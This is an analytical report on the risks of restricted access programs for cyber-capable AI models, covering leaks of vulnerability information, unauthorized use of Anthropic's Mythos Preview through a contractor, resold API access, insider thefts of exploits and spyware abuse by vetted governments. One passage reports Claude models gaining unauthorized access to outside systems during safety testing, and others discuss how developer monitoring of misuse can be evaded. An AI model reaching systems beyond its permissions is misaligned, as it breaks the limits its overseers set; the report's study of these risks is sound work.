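FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025) argues that the restriction "appears to confirm" that Beijing passes MAPP information to its hackers. FDD, a Washington think tank that wants other American companies to cut off Chinese firms too, overstates the evidence, because Microsoft would have had good reason to send these firms less even if its inquiry had found nothing. FDD also says that Microsoft reportedly suspected a Chinese group of using MAPP in the 2021 attacks on its Exchange email software, which hit tens of thousands of organisations.

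### Laws that send flaws to governments

Microsoft's new restriction depends on the laws a member is subject to, regardless of the member's own record. A government can require a company to break a non-disclosure agreement it has signed with another company.

Since September 2021, China has required companies that make network products to report flaws in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them, usually long before a patch exists. The rule encourages others who discover flaws to report them too. FDD describes the duty more broadly, as also binding researchers. It adds that a 2017 law requires companies to help with national intelligence work, and that many firms reportedly volunteer flaws to a database run by a group under the Ministry of State Security in return for financial benefits.

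The 48-hour deadline may not cover a MAPP notice, because it applies to flaws in a company's own products and MAPP tells Chinese members about flaws in Microsoft's. The intelligence law is much vaguer, and a firm would probably find it hard to refuse an official request.

Microsoft can't easily solve this by choosing its Chinese partners more carefully. In The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025), the researcher Mei Danowski thought it reasonable to admit VenusTech and NSFOCUS, two long-standing candidates with large global businesses, if they were not on a sanctions list. But experts in the same article explained that Chinese security firms differ in how willing they are to help with offensive hacking, and Microsoft has no list where it can look that up.

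The 2021 rule also affects the AI programs, even without Chinese members. If Anthropic finds a flaw in a Chinese company's software and reports it privately, the company has two days to tell the ministry, while Anthropic may keep the flaw from the public for up to 90 days. A Glasswing partner that uses Mythos to find a flaw in a product it sells in China would seem to have the same duty.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act imposes a narrower duty from 11 September 2026. The maker of a digital product must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in it, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The warning goes to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally passes it to its counterparts in other countries where people use the product, though it can delay this on security grounds.

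The European reporting duty applies only to flaws that at least one attacker already has, so most of the flaws in Anthropic's backlog would never fall under it. Reporting a flaw could expose it to more attackers, because officials in many countries may hear of it before anyone can patch it, and a database of such reports is worth stealing. By contrast, a Chinese maker must report even a flaw that no attacker has found, which gives the state a much larger stock of secrets and more time to use them.

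### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

The first known leak from an AI defender program began on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the program. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported two weeks later that a handful of people in a private online forum had started using Claude Mythos Preview that day. They belonged to a Discord channel whose members collect information about unreleased AI models, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed where to find the model from information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.

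The group used Mythos regularly and proved it to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) noted that the group still had access when the story came out on 21 April. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* said the group used it for harmless tasks, not cyberattacks, and the members reportedly said they were curious. That claim is weak evidence because people caught with unauthorised access would say it anyway, but members planning an attack would have been foolish to show a journalist their access.

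Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the intrusion had reached its core systems or gone beyond that vendor. The company doesn't appear to have published any findings since, so the number of requests the group made and the date it lost access are still unknown.

A developer can cut off leaked access only after somebody notices it, and in this case unauthorised users spent two weeks using the most restricted model Anthropic offered. Anthropic's statement refers to a "report", which suggests, but does not prove, that the company's own monitoring had missed them. Harmless use may be harder to spot than an attack, since a request to build a simple web page could come from any user.

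Anthropic had chosen about 50 organisations as Glasswing partners with great care, but the model leaked through a supplier, and none of the partners seems to have been at fault. Everyone who helps a developer run a restricted model can also reach it, but a list of admitted defenders doesn't include them.

David Lindner, head of security at Contrast Security, found the leak unsurprising. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that each addition to the "elite group" made a leak more likely. That seems right in general, though this leak happened in a different way. Lindner also said that if a random Discord forum had got in, China already had too. A determined intelligence service could probably have found the same opening, but nobody has shown that one did.

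### Resold access

Outsiders can also buy access from an account holder, who passes their requests to the model and returns the answers. The developer sees one customer, who may have been properly vetted, and knows nothing about the people sending the requests.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that this trade was helping attackers. It had seen a marked rise since September in attacks using AI agents, and attributed their low cost largely to freely available hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). An API is the interface through which programs send requests to a model. Many of the frameworks started as tools for authorised testers, so attackers were also using software built for defenders.

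The NCSC report is evidence of a market for illicit access in general. The NCSC did not say that anyone was reselling Mythos or OpenAI's Red models. It thought the attackers had gained speed and persistence but no new capability, and that ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly everything it had seen. A login to a cyber-permissive model would presumably fetch a higher price in that market than an ordinary one, which would give a vetted user with money troubles a reason to sell.

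### How the risk grows with the number of partners

Lindner's point about numbers has a simple mathematical form. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each partner has a 1% chance of leaking in any given year and that partners leak independently of one another. One partner then keeps the secret for the year with probability 0.99. For *n* partners to keep it, all of them have to succeed, and the probability of that is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. If *p* is each partner's chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is:

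1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each partner independently has a 1% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 39% with 50 partners, about the size of Glasswing at its launch. With 200 partners, roughly its size after June, the chance is 87%. To keep the yearly risk for 200 partners down to 10%, each would need a chance of leaking of about one in 1,900, which would be hard for any organisation with thousands of staff to achieve.

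The chance of a leak depends as much on how long partners hold a secret as on how many partners hold it. If the risk accumulates evenly over the year, 200 partners who hold a secret for 90 days pose about the same total risk as 50 who hold it for a year. If the 200 partners hold it for only two weeks, the longest notice in the SharePoint case, the chance of a leak falls to about 7%. Telling partners late is therefore a good way to limit leaks, but it gives them less time to prepare.

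The 1% is invented, and MAPP's history suggests that it may be too high. If MAPP had 100 members (also an illustrative number) throughout its first 17 years, one confirmed leak gives a rate of 0.06% per member per year. Including the suspected leaks of 2021 and 2025 raises the rate to 0.18%. For 200 partners, the yearly risk of at least one leak would be 11% at the lower rate and 30% at the higher. Both figures are probably too low because they leave out undetected leaks, and a spy who obtained a MAPP notice would avoid publishing it.

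The assumption of independence is also wrong, because partners share contractors. Suppose 200 partners never leak anything themselves but all rely on one contractor, which has a 1% chance of leaking each year. The annual chance of at least one leak is then 1%, compared with 87% for 200 independent partners that each have a 1% chance. The average is two exposed partners a year in both cases, but independent partners usually produce a few small leaks a year, while the shared contractor rarely leaks and exposes all 200 partners when it does.

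Real programs have both independent and shared risks. If 50 partners each have a 1% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 39%. Adding a shared contractor with a 5% chance of leaking raises that only to 43%, but it also creates a 5% chance that all 50 leak in the same year, which would essentially never happen if their risks were independent.

The Mythos leak was a small example of this, since a breach at Mercor helped people get in through a different company. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined another example, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems on four occasions during safety testing. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. No secrets leaked from a defender program, but one supplier's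 error produced four incidents, and someone who treated them as independent accidents would have looked for the cause in the wrong place.

### Why an early leak costs more

The formula counts leaks but doesn't measure their severity, which depends heavily on how much of the head start remains. If open models lag by about eight months, as Ee and Kraprayoon estimated, an access leak in the first week gives outsiders nearly all of that time, unless the developer cuts it off, while a leak in the seventh month gives them a few weeks. The Discord group got in on the first day, when access was most valuable. On the same estimate, an illicit login to Mythos Preview would be worth little by December, but one to Mythos 5.2, which came out only in November, would be worth a great deal.

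A findings leak does the most harm when no patch is ready. The 2012 code became public two days after a patch was available, so careful organisations could protect themselves. In 2025 attackers knew of the SharePoint flaws a day before the first patch and about two weeks before a complete one. For many of the flaws in Anthropic's backlog, nobody can say when a patch will arrive. Better public models will eventually let attackers find those flaws themselves, but until then a leaked list would save them the work of searching.

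## What happens when a vetted insider sells or misuses the tools?

Two American prosecutions show much more fully than the Microsoft cases what a trusted person can do. In one, the head of a company that builds hacking tools for Western governments sold them to a Russian broker. In the other, three people carried out ransomware attacks although their job was to help victims of such attacks. Most vetting processes would probably have approved all three employers.

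### Peter Williams and Trenchant

Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris, finds zero-days and builds exploits for them, which it sells only to the US government and its allies. Peter Williams, an Australian, had an ideal background for the work. *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, published in the security newsletter Zero Day, describes his years at Australia's signals intelligence agency, where his team searched equipment for hidden flaws before the government allowed it on classified networks. By 2016 he had joined one of the firms that later became Trenchant, and in October 2024 he became Trenchant's general manager.

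By then he had been selling its products for two and a half years. In April 2022 he opened an anonymous email account under the name John Taylor and contacted Operation Zero, a Russian broker that buys and resells exploits. His first contract was for about $240,000 in cryptocurrency, and one in December 2023 was for $2 million. He sold at least eight exploit components in all. He was due more than $4 million under the contracts but received about $1.3 million, probably because much of the money depended on the exploits continuing to work. In one case he agreed to provide at least three months of technical support at $10,000 a month.

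Trenchant kept its code on an air-gapped network, which had no connection to the internet. This kept outsiders away but did not stop Williams, who had "super user" access and could see all the data, activity and logs on the network. He copied the tools to a portable hard drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney. He then moved them to a personal computer, removed anything that pointed to him or Trenchant, and sent them to the broker.

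In October 2024 the FBI warned Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. The company opened an inquiry and had Williams oversee the investigator. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* (2026) reports that the inquiry found no breach of the secure network, except that a former employee had once connected an air-gapped device to the internet. In February 2025 Williams suspended a developer during a video call, and the company later fired him. Colleagues told the developer that Trenchant suspected him of stealing exploits for the Chrome browser. He said he had worked only on iPhones and had no access to the Chrome exploits.

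Williams knew that the FBI was running its own investigation. In June 2025 he signed another contract, for $500,000, and delivered the code a few days before agents first interviewed him. He told them that an insider could probably have copied the code to a portable device without triggering an alarm, which was what he had done. At a second interview, in August, the agents showed him his contracts and payment receipts, and he confessed.

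In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. Prosecutors had asked for nine years. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts his employer's loss at $35 million. That figure seems to have started as Williams's own estimate of the value of just two of the tools, and the companies' evidence about their losses is sealed. Zero Day reported that in May the court ordered him to pay the companies $10 million on top of an earlier $1.3 million. Prosecutors accused neither Trenchant nor L3Harris of wrongdoing, according to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits*.

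### Where the exploits went

American officials say that Operation Zero resold some of the tools to at least one unauthorised user. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) reported that Williams recognised that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero. He then sold Operation Zero at least one more tool.

Little is publicly known beyond that point. Operation Zero advertises the Russian government as a customer, but prosecutors have not publicly shown that Russia received these tools. Williams's lawyer argued that prosecutors had no evidence he knew or intended that Russia would receive them. The lawyer also said the tools were unclassified commercial products and that Williams had chosen those he thought least likely to cause harm. Prosecutors said the exploits could have given access to millions of devices but never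 named the affected software. The intelligence agencies' statement about the damage is sealed, so the judge knew more about the harm than the public does.

In March 2026, Google and the security firm iVerify described Coruna, a powerful iPhone hacking toolkit. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) reported that it might have originated in the United States and had reached both foreign spies and criminals. This shows how widely such tools can spread, but it is not evidence that Williams sold this one.

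On the day of the sentencing, the US government imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and five associated people and companies. It was the first use of a law against serious theft of American trade secrets. One of the associates, Oleg Kucherov, is a suspected member of Trickbot, a gang that has attacked American hospitals with ransomware. Sanctions may make Operation Zero's business harder, but according to the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026), Zelenyuk had already set up a company in the United Arab Emirates, probably in part to get around sanctions on Russian bank accounts.

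Also, only a patch can disable a stolen exploit, whatever sanctions are imposed, and the patch also makes the exploit useless to the governments that paid for it. Trenchant's customers therefore had a reason to leave the flaws open, which a defender in an AI program would not normally have.

### The incident responders who joined BlackCat

Ransomware locks a victim's files, and the attackers demand money to unlock them or to keep stolen data private. Attacked companies often hire an incident-response firm to investigate, and sometimes a negotiator to deal with the attackers. Ryan Goldberg managed incident response at Sygnia, and Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino were negotiators at DigitalMint.

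In 2023 the three men started working with BlackCat, also called ALPHV, a gang that supplied ransomware to other criminals. Its developers maintained the software and the extortion platform, while its affiliates chose and attacked the victims. The three agreed to give the gang 20% of any ransom and keep the rest, according to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* (2026).

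The three men attacked at least five companies. TechRadar's *Ransomware negotiator jailed for 70 months* lists a medical device company in Florida, a drug company in Maryland, a doctor's office and an engineering company in California, and a drone manufacturer in Virginia. Only the medical device company paid. The attackers demanded $10 million from it and got about $1.2 million in Bitcoin, which would have left roughly $320,000 for each man. Patient data from the doctor's office leaked.

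Martino did far more damage through his job at DigitalMint, which assigned him to negotiate for five clients that BlackCat had attacked. He secretly told the gang how much the clients' insurance covered and what they would pay, and the gang paid him. According to CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months* (2026), he told one BlackCat affiliate to keep refusing his offers until he learned the client's maximum. In the official chat, which DigitalMint and the client could read, he offered $1 million on behalf of a hospitality company and called it "a very serious offer". The company eventually paid almost $16.5 million.

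The five clients paid $75.3 million in total. The largest payment, nearly $26.8 million, came from a nonprofit. The clients would presumably have paid something even with an honest negotiator, so Martino's betrayal accounts for only part of the total, but nobody can say how much.

A judge sentenced Goldberg and Martin to four years each at the end of April 2026, and Martino received 70 months on 9 July. The Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced* (2026) reports that the authorities had seized $10 million in assets from Martino. If most of that came from his crimes, he made many times more from selling clients' secrets than from attacking companies.

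### Motive, opportunity and detection

High pay doesn't seem to prevent insider theft. Williams earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant during the years he was stealing from it, including more than $775,000 in 2024. His family told the court about depression, exhaustion and the pressure of being the only earner. Prosecutors pointed to more than $700,000 spent on holidays and a taste for expensive watches. Both accounts may be true, but a check at the time of hiring wouldn't have helped much in either case, since Williams traced his depression to 2020, at least four years after he joined. His spending was a possible warning sign, but a purchase such as a used Porsche would not look unusual on his salary.

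Williams's rank gave him his opportunity. Somebody has to administer a secure network, and that person can usually copy what is on it. Martino had an opportunity because a negotiator has to know what the client will pay. The three men's attacks depended less on their employers. They had learned their skills in the security industry, but the ransomware came from BlackCat, so restricting the tools at Sygnia or DigitalMint would not have stopped them.

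Neither Trenchant nor DigitalMint discovered the culprit on its own. The FBI told Trenchant that unauthorized people had its code, two and a half years after Williams first contacted the broker. DigitalMint learned about Martino from the Justice Department in April 2025, two years after he began betraying clients, and dismissed him immediately. Both men could influence what their employers saw. Williams oversaw the inquiry into his own thefts, while Martino communicated with the gang through a private channel and convincingly pretended to do his job in the official one.

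Tom Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, argued that L3Harris was already "inside the tent" as a defence contractor and must have had fairly strict security procedures. He expected, probably rightly, that governments would demand better checks on staff rather than stop buying from private firms, because they can't build every exploit themselves. He also accepted that some secrets will leak wherever the work is done. Williams's career illustrates this, since stricter checks would favour a former intelligence officer like him.

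### How far can vetting individuals help?

Goldberg could have given honest and impressive answers to OpenAI's questions about identity and professional use. The background checks in Anthropic's Red Team tier might not have caught Martino either. DigitalMint ran background checks, and according to court records Martino was already committing crimes when it hired him in 2022. Background checks find recorded offences and give little warning about someone whose crimes are still undetected.

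Screening also works poorly when very few people are dishonest. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people have access to a restricted tool and 10 of them would misuse it. A screening process that catches half of those 10 and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else would flag 5 dishonest people and about 200 honest ones. An employer that rejected everyone flagged would turn away about 40 honest people for each dishonest one, and 5 dishonest people would still have access.

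Nobody knows how often vetted staff abuse their access, because there is no reliable count of how many people have it or how many abuse it without being caught. The known cases are also a skewed sample. Williams came under suspicion because his code turned up with another broker, and an insider who sold a single exploit to a discreet buyer might never attract attention. But four memorable offenders can also make a rare crime seem common. Before Williams, according to Zero Day, the known sellers were generally independent researchers who sold their own work to countries on good terms with the US.

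Counts of criminal advertisements don't show how often vetted insiders sell their access. The security firm Flashpoint found about 34 posts a day on the dark web about insider access over the year to July 2026, and 75% came from insiders offering to sell it themselves, according to TechRadar's *Are employees to blame for rise in insider access threats?* (2026). Some of those posts may be scams or repeats. The figure also doesn't include how many employees had access to sell, or how many of them had passed any vetting beyond an ordinary job interview.

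### Has anyone misused an AI defender program?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of a vetted user misusing access to Anthropic's or OpenAI's defender programs. The closest case is the contractor's employee whose access let a Discord group use Mythos Preview, but that person worked for a supplier and was not an admitted defender.

This is only mildly reassuring because the programs are new. The public learned of Williams's thefts three and a half years after they began. Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty more than two and a half years after their attacks began. On a similar timetable, if someone began abusing OpenAI's program when it opened in February, the public would not find out until late 2028 or 2029. A developer that catches an abuser sooner may close the account without announcing it.

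Monitoring by the AI developer offers a chance, which Trenchant lacked, to notice misuse. This should help most against someone like Goldberg, because if a tester used Mythos to break into a company that had not agreed to a test, the requests might identify the target. Monitoring would help much less against someone like Williams, because asking for exploits is a routine part of an exploit developer's job, and the request looks the same whether the result goes to a client or a broker.

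The employer might notice even less. Williams stole finished products that Trenchant knew it owned, so the company could recognise its code when it surfaced elsewhere. A dishonest user of a cyber-permissive model could have it write a new exploit and sell that, and the employer would be missing nothing. The conversation records might then be the only evidence. Under Anthropic's plan for customers with zero data retention, those records would be kept in the customer's own storage, where an administrator with access like Williams's might be able to delete them.

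## What happened when intrusion tools were sold only to vetted governments?

An insider stole Trenchant's tools, but other firms have deliberately sold similar tools to dozens of governments. Most of the known harm came from customers who had passed the sellers' checks. These firms sell spyware, software that secretly copies messages and files from a phone. The best-known example is Pegasus, made by the Israeli firm NSO Group. It can infect a phone without the owner opening or tapping anything, which is called a "zero-click" attack.

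Companies have sold spyware to governments for roughly two decades, so the trade is a long test of selling a dangerous capability only to approved states for approved purposes.

### What the sellers promised

The sellers promised to screen their customers. NSO says it sells only to government intelligence agencies and law enforcement, as Rijtano (2026) notes in *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*. Hacking Team, based in Milan, said it would not supply countries on American, EU, UN or NATO blacklists. Paragon Solutions, founded in Israel in 2019, went furthest, with an executive saying in 2021 that "authoritarian or non-democratic regimes would never be customers", according to *Virtue or Vice?* (2025) by Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that investigates spyware.

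Contracts restricted how approved customers could use the spyware. Paragon's contract with AISE, Italy's foreign intelligence agency, barred the agency from using the company's spyware, Graphite, against journalists and human rights activists. It also prohibited harming people merely because of their religion, ethnic group or political opinions. These terms appear in *Relazione sull’utilizzo dello spyware «Graphite»* (2025), a report by COPASIR, the parliamentary committee that oversees Italy's intelligence services.

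NSO and Paragon needed export licences from Israel's defence ministry, and Hacking Team eventually needed one from Italy. The sellers said they would cut off any customer who abused the product.

### Hacking Team's own records

In July 2015, an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of emails, invoices and source code from the spyware company Hacking Team, so anyone could compare the company's promises with its records. Its customers included Sudan, Ethiopia, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Azerbaijan and Uzbekistan. It had billed Sudan's intelligence service €480,000 in 2012, despite a UN arms embargo. When UN investigators later asked about Sudan, the company said it had no current business there, which avoided the question of past sales. An internal list marked Sudan as "not officially supported", so someone at the company evidently knew the sale was a problem.

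The Ethiopian emails show more about how screening works after a sale. Citizen Lab reported in 2014 and 2015 that someone was using Hacking Team's spyware against journalists at a television station run by Ethiopian exiles. The company asked its Ethiopian customer to explain. According to Human Rights Watch, which studied the leaked emails, the customer answered that the target belonged to Ginbot 7, an opposition group that Ethiopia had declared a terrorist organisation. Hacking Team suspended the account but was soon discussing a new contract.

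The breach also leaked vulnerability findings. The published files contained working exploits for Adobe's Flash Player, which ran on a huge number of computers, and criminals were using them within days. Hacking Team had promised to sell only to governments, but because it failed to protect its own network, anyone could get the exploits.

### Pegasus in the hands of NSO's customers

Spyware has to run on the phone and contact a server, and both can leave traces in the phone's logs. In 2021 Amnesty International's Security Lab examined 67 phones whose numbers appeared on a leaked list of possible targets. It found signs of a Pegasus infection, or an attempted one, on 37 of them. Citizen Lab reviewed the method and considered it sound. The results show that customers who had passed NSO's screening were targeting journalists and activists. Amnesty did not choose the phones at random, so the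 results can't be used to estimate what share of all Pegasus targets such people made up.

In El Salvador, somebody used Pegasus against staff of the news outlet El Faro at least 226 times between June 2020 and November 2021, or about three times a week. The attacks became more frequent in the days before major investigations came out, according to *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus* (Smalley, 2026). That pattern would be hard to explain as criminal investigation.

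Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau seemed an ideal customer because it was a law enforcement agency in an EU member state. It requested the surveillance of Krzysztof Brejza, who was running the election campaign against the ruling party. Brejza told Rijtano that the attackers obtained 85,000 messages covering ten years, and that national television broadcast altered versions to discredit him.

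The European Parliament set up an inquiry into such cases. NSO told the inquiry that it had supplied 14 EU countries and had ended its contracts with two of them. Sophie in 't Veld, who led the drafting of the inquiry's report, said national governments mostly refused to cooperate, citing national security. In June 2023 Parliament recommended that states notify people they had put under surveillance, that independent bodies get the data they need to investigate abuses, and that the EU help victims with legal costs. Saskia Bricmont, another member of the inquiry, told Rijtano three years later that "nothing has been done".

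WhatsApp has made more progress than the politicians, partly because attackers sent Pegasus through its servers and it could investigate the attacks itself. AFP's *WhatsApp sues Israeli firm NSO over cyberespionage* (2019) reported that the lawsuit accused NSO of trying to infect about 1,400 devices, and that WhatsApp had found more than 100 human rights defenders and journalists among the targets.

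In WhatsApp's lawsuit, NSO argued that it only followed its customers' directions and shared their immunity as foreign states. A judge was unconvinced in 2020, and an appeals court rejected the immunity claim in 2021 (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *NSO Group lawsuit re hacking WhatsApp users*). According to WhatsApp's law firm, Davis Polk, NSO also objected that it could not legally hand over evidence containing state secrets, but the firm overcame the objection and questioned NSO executives in London.

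WhatsApp won the case in late 2024, and in May 2025 a jury awarded it $167.3 million in punitive damages. In October Judge Phyllis Hamilton reduced that to $4 million. She reasoned that courts had not yet seen enough smartphone surveillance cases to call NSO's conduct "particularly egregious", according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. Compensatory damages brought the final judgment to $4,447,190, according to Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025). That is about $3,200 per targeted device, which probably won't deter a company whose customers pay millions.

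The permanent injunction that Hamilton granted at the same time is a more serious threat to NSO. It forbids the company to target WhatsApp's users, and NSO had told the court that such an order could "force NSO Group out of business". But the injunction does not bind NSO's customers. According to Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026), Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during NSO's appeal, which challenges the liability finding, the injunction and the damages. MLex's *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation* (2026) reported that NSO was still filing arguments in August. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled.

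Enforcing the injunction has proved difficult. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, alleging that an investigator had found 23 new accounts with technical signs of NSO testing. WhatsApp withheld details of its detection methods because spyware companies could learn from them. In October Hamilton denied the request, ruling that the remaining evidence was not clear and convincing (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Disclosing detection methods to prove one violation may make the next one harder to detect.

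Victims have had less success than WhatsApp in suing NSO. The El Faro journalists wanted an American court to make NSO name the customer who had ordered the attacks. A judge dismissed their case on 30 September 2026, ruling that it did not belong in California. Their lawyers say in the Knight Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group* that they plan to appeal.

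### Paragon and Italy

Paragon thought it could avoid NSO's scandals by choosing better customers. Italy seemed to be one because it is a democracy whose laws regulate spyware. Both Italian intelligence agencies began working with Paragon in 2023.

Graphite could infect a phone through a flaw in WhatsApp. The attacker added the target to a WhatsApp group and sent a PDF file. When the phone automatically created a preview of the file, the malicious code ran and installed the spyware. WhatsApp fixed the flaw on 17 December 2024 and on 31 January 2025 warned roughly 90 people, seven of whom had Italian numbers.

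At least three of those seven were people whom Paragon's contract seemed to protect. Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia founded Mediterranea Saving Humans, which rescues migrants at sea. Francesco Cancellato edits Fanpage, a news site that had reported on links between extremists and the prime minister's party. Citizen Lab found traces of Graphite on the two activists' phones. It found none on Cancellato's, but warned that Android logs are patchy, so his phone could still have been infected.

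The Italian government first denied knowledge of the affair, but six days later admitted that it was a Paragon customer. In June 2025 COPASIR confirmed that the intelligence services had targeted Casarini and Caccia, and concluded that they had acted lawfully. The committee also reported that the services had kept to the contract, because they had targeted the men over possible involvement in irregular immigration and not "as human rights activists". On that reading, the clause gives activists little protection, since a government can nearly always describe an activist it wants to watch as something else. International IDEA (2025) noted a report that an official had described Mediterranea as a national security threat.

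The committee also did not explain a puzzling order of events. It wrote that the operation against the two men ended in May 2024, but that a government undersecretary authorised the use of Graphite in that operation on 5 September.

The case of the journalist Cancellato is still unsolved. Committee members searched for his number in the Graphite systems at both agencies and found no sign of surveillance. They noted that Paragon let customers in other countries target Italian numbers. Osservatorio Nessuno's *Italy's intelligence oversight committee COPASIR report on Graphite spyware raises more questions* (2025) asked whether the committee had trusted what the software displayed too much. A week after the committee published its findings, Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught* identified two more targets, Cancellato's colleague Ciro Pellegrino and a prominent European journalist who wished to remain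 anonymous. The attacker had used the same account against both, so Citizen Lab concluded that a single Paragon customer was responsible.

In March 2026 Italian prosecutors confirmed that someone had hacked Cancellato's phone (Citizen Lab, *Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with Paragon Spyware*, 2026). The attack came on the same night as those on Casarini and Caccia, but the prosecutors found no link to Italy's domestic intelligence agency (Blueprint for Free Speech, *Italian hacking scandal exposes the myth of ‘ethical spyware’*). The timing suggests that one operator attacked all three phones, and Italy has admitted targeting two of the men. If the operator was Italian, it must have either kept Cancellato out of the records the committee searched or used a system the committee did not search. Nobody has publicly shown that either happened.

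Paragon and Italy also disagree about who ended the relationship. Paragon says it cut ties after Italy refused its offer to help investigate the Cancellato case, according to The Record. Italian intelligence sources told Il Sole 24 Ore that the two sides agreed to suspend Graphite on 14 February 2025 and signed a termination on 12 April. The sources said they had turned down Paragon's help because it would have exposed their operations. The suspension covered only new targets and came two weeks after WhatsApp's warnings made the affair public.

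Paragon may have wanted to help at first, but *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana* (Violante, 2026) reports that in June 2026 it had still not answered Italian magistrates' requests for information. Ending one supplier's contracts also may not have protected Italy's rescue groups. *Der Angriff auf uns ist Teil eines Angriffs auf die Demokratie* (Biselli, 2026) reports that in November forensic analysts found what appears to be a different company's spyware on the phone of a spokeswoman for another group, Sea-Watch. Sea-Watch has filed a criminal complaint, and it isn't yet clear who was responsible.

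### Why vetting the customer didn't work

A spyware company is supposed to police the customers who pay it. In 2021 NSO said that it had ended five contracts after investigating abuse, at a cost of more than $100 million, or over $20 million per contract on average. This shows that NSO sometimes acted, but also that finding abuse is expensive for the seller. It may also drive away other customers, since an intelligence agency would hesitate to buy from a firm known for examining its clients' targets and reporting what it finds.

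Customers also hide their use of the tools from the vendor. Paragon told COPASIR that it had no access to the identities of the people its customers targeted. Graphite records each use, but the records stay on the customer's premises. The customer can delete the information collected about a target, though not the separate log of who did what. This suits an agency that doesn't want a foreign company to know whom it is investigating, but it also means the company can't know whether customers are obeying its contract.

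Outsiders noticed the abuses instead. WhatsApp and Apple warned targets, and Citizen Lab and Amnesty examined their phones. Yet COPASIR, the body meant to protect Italians from abuse by their intelligence services, saw the warnings partly as a problem. It asked parliament and the government to consider rules to stop messaging companies from revealing legitimate operations, perhaps by having an official body check each case before a company warns its users. Such a rule might protect a real counterterrorism investigation, but in this affair it would have let the Italian state decide whether Casarini could learn that the state was spying on him.

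Restrictions on what the tools could be used for had little force because the buyer decided what those restrictions meant. Ethiopia called an opposition group terrorist, and Italy suspected sea rescuers of aiding illegal immigration. Both governments could cite their own laws. A private company in another country is badly placed to dispute how a government applies its own definition of terrorism, especially if the company has seen none of the evidence.

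Cutting off a customer comes too late for the people it has already hacked. It can't return Brejza's messages or undo their effect on the campaign. The threat of being cut off might still deter a government that expects the seller to discover misuse, but a government that controls the records has little reason to expect that.

### The sellers' reply

Spyware companies answer that police and intelligence agencies need their products because criminals use encrypted messages. NSO's spokesman told CyberScoop that its technology had proven value against terrorism and serious crime. COPASIR's findings lend this some support. AISE used Graphite to look for fugitives and to investigate fuel smuggling, espionage, terrorism and organised crime, and both agencies told the committee that they had intercepted the live communications of an extremely small number of people.

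WhatsApp's count is also consistent with much lawful use. The human rights defenders and journalists it identified made up at least 7% of the roughly 1,400 targets in 2019. Some of the rest were probably criminals, and others may have been diplomats, lawyers or politicians. NSO could be right that most targets were legitimate and still have enabled attacks on more than 100 journalists and activists in a single campaign. No one outside the trade can calculate an overall rate of abuse, because neither sellers nor governments publish their targets.

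The companies also point to contracts they have refused or ended. NSO said in 2021 that it had turned down more than $300 million in sales over human rights concerns, and according to later filings in the WhatsApp case, it had disconnected ten customers. The refusals deserve some credit, because refusing a sale prevents harm that ending one can't. But a disconnection isn't always permanent. The New York Times reported in 2022 that NSO cut off Saudi Arabia after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi and reconnected it the following year.

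Paragon had the most restrictive sales policy of the three, and it still supplied a government that hacked two activists. This is strong evidence that a seller can't solve the problem by dealing only with democracies. Such a policy probably does reduce abuse, since few people would expect Italy to treat its critics as Sudan does, but it can't make the contract enforceable.

### Export controls, blacklists and a voluntary code

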